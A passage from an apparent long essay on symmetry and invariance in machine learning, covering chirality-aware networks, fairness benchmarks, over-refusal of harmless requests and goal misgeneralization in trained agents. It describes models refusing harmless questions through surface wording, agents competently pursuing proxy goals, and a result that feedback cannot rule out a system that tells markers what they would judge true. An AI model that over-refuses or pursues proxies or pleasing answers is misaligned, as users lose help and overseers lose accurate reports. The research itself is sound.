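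Reflection invariance is useful for predicting the many properties that mirror forms share, including their energy in isolation. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) describes it as desirable for many prediction tasks. But it causes errors when a property differs between the two forms. For example, they rotate polarised light by equal angles in opposite directions, so if the true value is y for one form, it is −y for the other. Xie, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *GSF-χ*, give the resulting minimum error. The variance of y and −y is y², so a reflection-invariant network's mean squared error over the pair is at least y².

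The difference can also matter to a patient. Levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is one of two mirror forms of dopa. *Chirality of New Drug Approvals (2013–2022)* recounts that a mixture of both forms, which researchers began investigating in 1967, relieved symptoms very effectively but had unacceptable side effects. The body cannot turn the other form into dopamine, the substance that patients lack. According to *Continuous flow asymmetric synthesis of chiral active pharmaceutical ingredients*, levodopa is sold as a single form because the other form has severe side effects. The forms of ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug, differ in toxicity to the eye, and doctors now use only one, according to *Stereoselectivity in Cell Uptake by SLC22 Organic Cation Transporters*.

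Ignoring reflection would be a much smaller mistake for ibuprofen than for dopa. Manufacturers usually sell ibuprofen as a mixture of its two mirror-image forms, and the body converts about 60% of the less active form into the active one. The shape of a molecule alone isn't enough to tell how much the difference between its mirror-image forms matters.

Thalidomide is the most famous example, but it is more complicated. Companies sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, with both mirror-image forms in the drug, and it caused severe limb malformations in babies whose mothers took it. *Understanding the Thalidomide Chirality in Biological Processes by the Self-disproportionation of Enantiomers* traces the claim that only the S form causes birth defects to animal experiments that Blaschke and colleagues published in 1979. Their paper suggested that selling the R form alone could have prevented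 the disaster.

However, the two forms convert into each other. *The contribution of cyclic imide stereoisomers on cereblon-dependent activity* (Amako, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2025) cites a half-life of 2.3 hours for this conversion in human blood. In a buffer solution at body temperature, the excess of one form over the other halves in about three hours. A sample that starts as pure R is therefore about 25% S after three hours and 37.5% S after six. A patient who took only the R form would soon have both, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* concludes that a stable, harmless version would be very difficult to make.

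The conversion also makes it hard to attribute an effect to one form. The better-established difference is that the S form binds about ten times more strongly to cereblon, a protein through which thalidomide harms embryos. A network that predicts binding should therefore distinguish the two forms. But a designer would be wrong to conclude from its predictions that R tablets are safe, because the predictions don't account for the body later converting some of the R form into the S form.

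### A blind network can still pass a test

DimeNet++ cannot represent a molecule's handedness because it uses only atom types, distances and angles, so it should score 50% when it has to name which of two mirror-image forms a molecule has. Yet it scored 65.7% on real molecules in a 2022 study by Morehead and Cheng, which could be mistaken for a modest ability to recognise handedness. Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025), in *Chi-Geometry*, attribute the score to accidental correlations in the data, such as one form being more common among molecules with a certain composition. When they generated artificial molecules with random atoms and positions to minimise such correlations, DimeNet++ identified 51% of one form and 49% of the other.

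A network can account for reflection symmetry and still distinguish a molecule from its mirror image if it is equivariant instead of invariant. An equivariant network carries quantities like the signed volume, which change sign when the molecule is reflected. *Parity-equivariant prediction of conformer-resolved electronic circular dichroism spectra accelerates absolute configuration assignment* (2026) explains that such a network must keep the quantities that change sign separate from those that don't. Weaver and Lupo Pasini built an equivariant network in which every atom exchanges information directly with every other, and added a record of the original bonds. It identified both mirror-image forms with 97% to 100% accuracy, including cases where the atoms that determined the form were nine bonds from the centre.

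Removing the invariance doesn't guarantee success. Weaver and Lupo Pasini also tested an ordinary network that received the coordinates and had no built-in reflection symmetry. It could in principle have learned to recognise handedness, but it did no better than chance.

Some tasks need both kinds of output. Xie and colleagues predict a spectrum that measures how differently a molecule absorbs left- and right-handed polarised light. Mirror forms have the same number of peaks at the same positions, but the peaks have opposite signs. Let χ be the molecule's handedness, +1 or −1, and F(χ) the network's internal description of the molecule. Xie and colleagues run the network with both values and calculate

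even part = (F(χ) + F(−χ))/2 and odd part = (F(χ) − F(−χ))/2.

Reversing χ doesn't change the even part but flips the sign of the odd part. The network therefore predicts the number and positions of the peaks from the even part. It predicts their signs from the odd part, with the even part as context, so that the predicted signs always reverse when χ does.

This design guarantees that predictions for mirror forms are consistent, but they can still be wrong. For molecules whose handedness comes from a twist around an axis, the network predicted which way they rotate light with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier model trained on the same data. But for the more common molecules whose handedness comes from a single atom, it predicted only 53.8% of peak signs correctly, barely better than guessing.

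Networks that generate new molecules usually start from random noise, which has no preferred handedness, and an equivariant network cannot introduce a preference. The robot has the same difficulty with a crate in the exact middle of the corridor. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) concludes that models working from distances and angles produce the two mirror-image forms at random. Removing the symmetry from the architecture may not be enough, because the model may learn the same symmetry from its training data, as *Boltzmann-Expected Molecular Design with Decoupled Annealing Flows* (2026) points out.

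### Training discards the difference

A network may not learn to use a difference between two situations, even when the input contains that difference and the architecture can represent it. The classic demonstrations date from 2018 and 2019 and used image classifiers that are small by present standards.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that turns an image into a long list of numbers that can be turned back into the exact image. It chooses a label using only a few of these numbers, one for each possible class. The researchers combined the class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then reconstructed an image from the combination. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. This worked for handwritten digits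 and for photographs in 1,000 categories. A related attack on a standard network had similar results, although it matched the outputs only approximately.

They suggest this happens because standard training rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for finding more. They tested this by adding one pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated the label. A standard network made no errors in training. When they removed the pixel, the network misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, although the digits were as legible as before.

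Their remedy was to train a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the first classifier ignored, while training the main network to make that prediction impossible. The main network then had to put everything relevant to the label into the numbers the first classifier used. This reduced the invertible network's error on digits without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, but it still misread about a third of them.

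### Robustness to small changes can hide large ones

The 2019 paper dealt with a safety measure that can make this kind of blindness worse. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that nobody would notice. Designers therefore train classifiers to keep the same label within some distance ε of each training image:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever the distance from x to x′ is at most ε.

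If the true answer changes within that distance, a classifier that satisfies this condition and labels x correctly must be wrong about some x′.

Choosing a smaller ε does not always avoid the conflict. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. Adding noise too faint to see changed the image by a distance of 24.3, measured across all its pixels, while removing the ball changed it by only 23.2. Any ε large enough to protect against the noise therefore also requires the classifier to ignore the ball's removal.

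They then measured the effect on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts, rotations and changes of size, and copied over the pixels that seemed to matter. This changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When people labelled the altered images, their most common answer changed for 55 of them. On those images, an ordinary network agreed with the new human answer 54% of the time. A network trained to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time, presumably because it had learned to ignore such changes.

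The paper concludes that robust networks are more vulnerable to changes of meaning, but its evidence is mixed. The drop from 54% to 38% amounts to about nine images, and another robust network scored 58%. In a second test, the researchers changed many pixels slightly, which changed people's answers for 21 of the 100 images. Nearly every network, including the ordinary one, got all 21 wrong, so this test does not show that robust training made anything worse. The safest reading is that making a network robust to small changes can make it more likely to miss meaningful ones, and the argument about distances explains when it must.

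Later work suggests that designers can reduce both problems together. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained a convolutional network on altered images, some of which had changed in meaning and some of which had not. Training on both kinds at once made the network fairly robust to both, and worked better than training on one kind after the other. The study also found that an earlier algorithm for changing the meaning of images did not label the results correctly, so people labelled them instead.

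### A rule of equal treatment reaches too far

Language models can also miss a difference that matters by applying a fairness rule to questions it doesn't fit. A common fairness test swaps the social group in a question and checks that the answer stays the same, which treats the swap as a symmetry. Designers want this for most decisions about loans or jobs, but the answers to some questions depend on the group.

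Suppose a shop bans its employees from covering their heads. Under United States law, it may apply the ban to a job applicant who wears a baseball cap, but it must reasonably accommodate one who wears a hijab for religious reasons. A model that treats the two applicants the same in the name of equality gives the wrong legal answer.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects questions of this kind into eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four contain factual questions about religion, occupations, law and asylum. The other four contain questions about values, such as which of two assumptions about people is more harmful, or who should avoid wearing a ceremonial headdress to a costume party. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. The value questions assume moral positions that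 some readers will reject, so the researchers advise against averaging results across benchmarks.

They use two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between groups, out of the 1,000 that call for it. Let W be the number on which it wrongly distinguishes between them, out of the other 1,000. Then

difference awareness = A/1,000 and contextual awareness = A/(A + W).

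A model with A = 600 and W = 300 scores 0.60 and 0.67. Guessing scores one third on both measures. A model that always treats groups alike gets every equal-treatment question right but scores zero on difference awareness.

Existing tests would not reveal such a model's weakness. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 assumed groups should be treated alike. Two of the ten models they tested, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

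Wang and colleagues added four published debiasing instructions, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell on nearly every benchmark, including the factual ones. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was with the instructions added. The exception was the asylum benchmark, where the instructions may have encouraged models to grant one group's claim instead of denying both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

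These tests ran in late 2024, on models that are now old. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same four value benchmarks. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences, but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike when they have to decide in one step both whether a difference matters and what follows from it.

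To test this, they split the task in two. The model first decides whether group membership is relevant, then answers the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, even compared with prompts that included solved examples from the same benchmark. They also searched seven models for neurons whose activity depended on whether the prompt called for equal or different treatment. When the prompt didn't specify either, the equal-treatment neurons were more active on over 70% of questions in six of the models. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on equal-treatment questions by about 20 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for randomly chosen neurons.

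This is good evidence that equal treatment is the default, but weaker evidence that the missing ability was already present, because difference awareness counts only half the questions. Overall accuracy averages the two halves, so we can calculate GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the other half.

| Benchmark | Correct where groups differ: one step → two steps | Correct where groups should be treated alike: one step → two steps |
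|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 42% | 97% → 96% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% → 44% | 92% → 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77% → 90% | 44% → 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 56% | 96% → 65% |

On the first two benchmarks, the model became better at recognising differences with almost no loss elsewhere. On the other two, it improved on one half of the questions but lost more on the other half. In the affirmative action benchmark, it had largely replaced one blanket rule with another. At the first step, it decided that group membership mattered in 97% of questions, when the correct figure was 50%.

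Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this shift and found it in most of the models. When they supplied the correct first-step decision, GPT-5.6 Luna got 92% of the affirmative action questions right where groups differ and, by the same calculation, 80% where they should be treated alike. So on that benchmark, the model's main difficulty was telling the two kinds of question apart, which is the ability in dispute. On the first two benchmarks, supplying the decision helped much less, and the model still got fewer than half of the questions right where groups differ.

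The experiments also limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models could not write out any reasoning before answering. A model that can do so might separate the two steps without being told to, but the experiments did not test this.

### The wording matches but the meaning differs

"How do I kill a frozen process?" is a harmless question about a computer, but it shares the word "kill" with questions about killing people. A model that refuses to answer it has mistaken similar wording for similar meaning. Researchers call this over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues cite XSTest, a 2024 test suite for such "exaggerated safety behaviours", to support their point that rigid rules can miss relevant differences.

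The difference here is present in the input, unlike in the hidden stairwell example, because the word "process" settles what the question means. The model can also make the opposite error and answer a dangerous request because the request uses harmless words. Reducing one error may increase the other. Developers want the model to refuse a dangerous request however it is worded. But if training extends refusal to everything that resembles a dangerous request, the model is likely to refuse harmless requests too, much as a large ε extends one image's label to pictures of something else.

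A test therefore needs to check both what should stay the same and what should change. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It starts with 40,000 pictures, each with five captions. It paraphrases each caption, for example by reordering clauses or replacing minor words with synonyms, and also creates false versions by changing one word. A good model should give the paraphrases nearly the same score as the original caption and give the false versions a lower one.

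The same design would suit refusals. "How do I stop a program that has hung?" should get the same help as the original question about the frozen process. Changing "process" to "neighbour" in the original question should turn help into refusal. A model that refuses everything passes the first check, because its response doesn't change, but fails the second. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" fails both, because it helps with the hung program but refuses the original question, and still refuses when "process" becomes "neighbour". Tests of models trained to ignore misleading cues need a similar second check, because such models may also stop responding to correct cues.

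Whoever builds such a test has to make sure that each paraphrase preserves the meaning and that each changed word alters it. The "divided by zero" paraphrase in *FormInv* does not preserve the meaning.

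## What does symmetry explain about goal misgeneralization?

Two goals can be as hard to tell apart as two similar corridors. Suppose the delivery robot has only carried parcels to the last room in the corridor. "Take the parcel to its addressee" and "drive to the end of the corridor" then earn the same reward. If the robot has learned to drive to the end, nobody will notice until someone sends a parcel to a room halfway along. The robot will still steer round every crate, but it will take the parcel to the last room instead of the addressee's.

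In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the system does nothing sensible. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

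Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour in the new environment, that it pursues some reward or that it follows a rule with no aim. The agent has misgeneralized if the goal-seeking explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-seeking when it went to its target's former location, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

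*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to all learning systems and requires that the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is only a failure of capability.

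### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training. After training, they placed the coin at random, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

This failure can be hard to see from the success rate alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Shah and colleagues found that their own agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

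Langosco and colleagues also looked at the two parts of their agent, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a coin there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. So one training run produced two proxies for the coin, "move right" in the actor and "reach the wall" in the critic.

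Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that coins scattered over the last fifth of each level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they then scattered the cheese over a growing region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

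### Two goals, one set of training data

These papers do not describe the failure as a symmetry, but we can read it as one. Suppose one designer wants an agent that collects coins and another wants one that reaches the end of the level. Both train on levels with the coin at the end, using the same algorithm and random seed. Their agents see the same first image, make the same first move and receive the same reward, and this continues at every later step. Let R be the true goal, R′ the proxy, D(R) everything the learner receives when the designer rewards R, L the training algorithm and z the seed. Then

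D(R) = D(R′), and therefore L(D(R), z) = L(D(R′), z).

Swapping the goals leaves the training data unchanged, so it must also leave the trained agent unchanged. The two designers get identical agents, and in a level where one agent cannot serve both goals, at least one designer gets the wrong behaviour. This is the same error floor as for invariant classifiers, with goals in place of inputs. If each goal is equally likely to be the true one, every algorithm fails in at least half of such cases. This explains why a correct reward isn't enough and why more training on the same levels doesn't help, but it doesn't predict which goal the agent will learn.

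Shah and colleagues give an example with numbers. An assistant learns how Alice chooses flights by giving weights to cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In training she twice picks a non-stop night flight over two flights with one stop:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's true score | Score with weights 1, −5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
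| Chosen, first time | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Chosen, second time | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

The weights in the last column fit both choices perfectly, but they would belong to someone who likes expensive night flights. Suppose the assistant must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 9. Alice's own scores for them are −4 and −12, but the learned scores are 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight.

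In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove exact results about this kind of ambiguity when an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour or from people's comparisons. For each source of data, they work out which changes to the reward no amount of data could reveal. For most of the sources they study, these include changes to the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the agent cannot reach the end without the coin or find a coin halfway.

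Such ambiguity is often harmless if the system stays in the same environment, because the candidate rewards all lead to the same behaviour. In an environment where very different events can happen, Skalse and colleagues conclude that nothing is guaranteed and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's own bias. They also show that even a small change in the environment can make the ambiguity harmful. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal chances, and the true reward is 1 in both. A reward of 101 in the first room and −99 in the second has the same average, so an expert would behave identically under either. If the action leads to the first room 60% of the time in a new building, the true average is still 1, but the other reward averages 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21.

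The symmetry is often only approximate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Keys never earned reward in training, so the data did distinguish collecting keys from opening chests, but an agent that overvalued keys lost very little reward. For cases like this, we need to know how much evidence is enough to overcome the learner's bias.

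### What breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because they depend on simpler features or bring more frequent feedback. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem. The agent seems to have preferred colour over shape.

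Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found a more complicated explanation. Most of their first 100 agents, which differed only in random seed, also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. The agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue grids, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green one. A green line doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that has learned to find its goal there goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both objects and may prefer the line because its shape is familiar.

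With plain black backgrounds, agents that had to choose between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour came from an arbitrary choice of grid. The seed can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a few agents would probably not reveal such a case, but a designer who trained only one agent might still get it.

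Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more regularity and the opposite preference. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were also fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs they had held back.

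Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then on another. After the second stage, they still placed some value on features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the agent relied on it more heavily and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. So the bias that breaks a tie depends on the training history as well as on the network and the seed. All three studies used convolutional networks in small mazes, and their disagreement about colour and shape is a reason not to expect one simple rule for larger systems.

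### How rare can the separating cases be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a few training situations do separate the true goal from the proxy. They call each situation a level, such as one maze layout with its objects in place. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. If the proxy is "go to the top-left corner", a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because a mouse could sit in the corner and never eat. An exception is a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy then earns zero reward and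 the mouse can't learn anything from the level.

Their first theorem shows how ordinary training can go wrong. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far below the best possible average return training may stop. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, this policy counts as good enough. If the share of distinguishing levels in use is β, the same policy's average loss in use can exceed βC. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 on average in training loses more than 0.8 in use. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on the learner's bias, which the theorem leaves out by design.

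They trained agents in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Levels where the goals agree | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | About 10% |
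| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys and 10 chests (approximately) | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly by the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. More training helped only a little. In the dish maze, agents that saw 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make ordinary training match most of the methods described below. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to be enough elsewhere.

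The dish maze also provides a fairly direct test of the symmetry reading. The agent sees the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids. One marks the cheese, and in the main experiments six identical grids mark the dish. If only one grid marks the dish, swapping the cheese and dish grids leaves every non-distinguishing level unchanged, and random initialisation favours neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training with one dish grid was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare, but extra copies of the dish grid made it much more likely to fail. We would expect this if a weak signal is enough when the learner has no initial bias, but a stronger one is needed as its bias towards the proxy grows.

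### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

If the levels that separate the goal from the proxy are rare, the designer can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure an agent's regret on a level, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. A second algorithm, called the adversary, then picks the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. If the mouse runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, and the adversary supplies more mazes of that kind. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the proxy is.

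Their second theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible under any mixture of levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret everywhere. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare that level was in training. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

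The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, and the wrong action earns 0 instead of 1. The best the agent can do is choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5 on each level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.5, so the theorem allows a regret of up to 0.5 + ε on every other level too, including levels where the agent could easily do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a refinement of the method that addresses this.

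It is important that the adversary looks for high regret and not simply for low return. For most training mixtures, when the researchers told it to minimise return, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the corner mazes it collected, and the agents learned almost nothing from these.

In the experiments, adversaries that searched for high-regret levels usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original mixture. In the corner maze, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. The best version kept a store of high-regret levels, made edited copies of them, and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

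That exact calculation is possible only because the mazes are small enough to solve. A more realistic version estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the keys-and-chests maze, an agent rarely gets a high return on a distinguishing level by luck, so this estimate was too low and the adversary missed those levels. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed that some trained agents still failed to get the cheese when it was in certain places.

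### When a transformation can separate two goals

Designers often add rotated or mirrored copies of their training situations, which seems an easy way to get the variety that prevents goal misgeneralization. The argument below uses the definition of a distinguishing level to derive when these copies can help. It is not a published result.

Let g be a transformation with an inverse, such as a quarter turn, that preserves how the world works and preserves the rewards of both goals. Each policy in a level θ then has a transformed copy in the level gθ, which earns the same return under the true goal R and the same return under the proxy R′. Write Best(R, θ) for the set of policies that are optimal for R in θ. If θ is non-distinguishing, then Best(R′, θ) lies inside Best(R, θ), and

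Best(R′, gθ) = g Best(R′, θ) ⊆ g Best(R, θ) = Best(R, gθ).

So gθ is non-distinguishing too. Because g has an inverse, it also maps distinguishing levels only to distinguishing levels, with the same C. The levels in an orbit are therefore either all distinguishing or all non-distinguishing. If 1 level in 1,000 is distinguishing and the designer includes all four quarter-turn rotations of every level, 4 in 4,000 are distinguishing, which is still 0.1%. Adding rotations also can't produce a distinguishing level if the original set had none.

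Rotating the dish maze moves the cheese and the dish together, so the cheese stays on the dish. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the dish" therefore earn the same reward in all four copies, and even a million rotated mazes would provide no more evidence of which goal the designer meant than the originals did.

Rotating a maze with the cheese in the top-left corner has a different effect, because the proxy "go to the top-left" does not rotate with the maze. In three of the four copies the cheese is in another corner, so about 75% of the levels now distinguish going to the cheese from going to the top-left, far above the 10% that ordinary training needed. A network with rotation built in gets the same benefit without extra data, since an equivariant policy cannot always head for the top-left. The rotated mazes are extrinsic, meaning that the original data contained none, so the designer adds new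 information by deciding that the cheese still earns the reward in them. A designer who wanted the mouse to go to the top-left corner would have to reward the rotated mazes differently.

But the rotation rules out only that one proxy. "Go to the corner nearest the cheese" rotates with the maze and earns full reward in all four copies. So training still doesn't settle whether the agent learned to go to the cheese or to the corner nearest it, and the difference will show up when the cheese is in the middle of the maze.

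A mouse could even ignore the cheese and visit every corner in turn. In an open 13-by-13 grid, the walk from the first corner to the last takes 36 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so this delay reduces the reward by only about 3.5%. Walls would lengthen the walk, but the policy's return might still be close enough to the best possible to be an acceptable result of ordinary training.

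A transformation can separate the true goal from a proxy goal only if it preserves the true goal and changes which actions would achieve the proxy goal. Moving the cheese off the dish does this. A designer who doesn't know which proxies the agent might learn cannot check this condition for all of them, which makes it harder to choose transformations.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments with different kinds of edit fit this argument. In their main method, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but it could not move the cheese. These edits aren't symmetries, because a new wall can change the best route. Like symmetries, though, they don't change whether a level is distinguishing, unless a wall cuts off the cheese. The researchers also tried unrestricted edits, which could move the cheese to a random place. When training began with no distinguishing levels,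 only the unrestricted edits could create some, and they did so reliably enough to prevent the failure.

Edits that cannot turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one are still useful once a few distinguishing levels exist. Every edited copy of a distinguishing level is also distinguishing, and the adversary copies mainly high-regret levels, so the share of distinguishing levels grows. An adversary limited to these edits did better than one whose edits usually turned distinguishing levels into ordinary ones. Rotation should also increase the share if the designer rotates only the levels on which the agent does badly, because each rare distinguishing level then becomes four. Rotating every level would leave the share unchanged.

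Adding symmetry without separating the goals also carries a risk, because symmetry helps an agent navigate unfamiliar mazes whichever goal it has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues that making a system's capabilities more robust, but not its goal, could make outcomes worse. For example, a robot that would otherwise get lost in a mirrored building and deliver nothing might instead find its way and deliver every parcel to the wrong room.

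### Where the reward runs out

The regret method needs a correct reward in the levels that separate the goals, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. In a maze, the program stores the cheese's location, so it can assign the correct reward. In practice, a designer's reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, and an adversary that searches for high regret would then train the system towards the mistake.

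The adversary also needs a simulator that can produce those levels. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same action in every case. To separate the two goals, somebody would have had to think of a world in which Alice preferred video calls. Training always holds many such features fixed, and an adversary can't vary a feature that the simulator doesn't represent.

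Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent images from 50 new CoinRun levels, without reward information, and it produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. It then showed a person one typical image for each goal, and the person picked the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% when nobody chose and it pursued the average of the two goals. A single yes-or-no answer is enough to identify the true goal if it is one of the two candidates. The method is a company's proprietary algorithm, tested here on only one game.

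All these agents are small, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each of theirs on one graphics processor in under two hours. The experiments show that the failure can happen and how it works, but not how common it is in large systems. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure.

For some goals, no reward that people can give will separate the true goal from the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system trained to answer questions, where the people marking its answers cannot observe everything it is asked about. An honest system reports what it believes, while another system gives whatever answer the markers would judge to be true. Both earn full reward as long as the markers are right. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee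 the honest system, even if every mark in training is correct. The two systems differ only where the markers would be wrong, and there the feedback would reward the dishonest answer.

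## What happens when language models are trained to ignore parts of a prompt?

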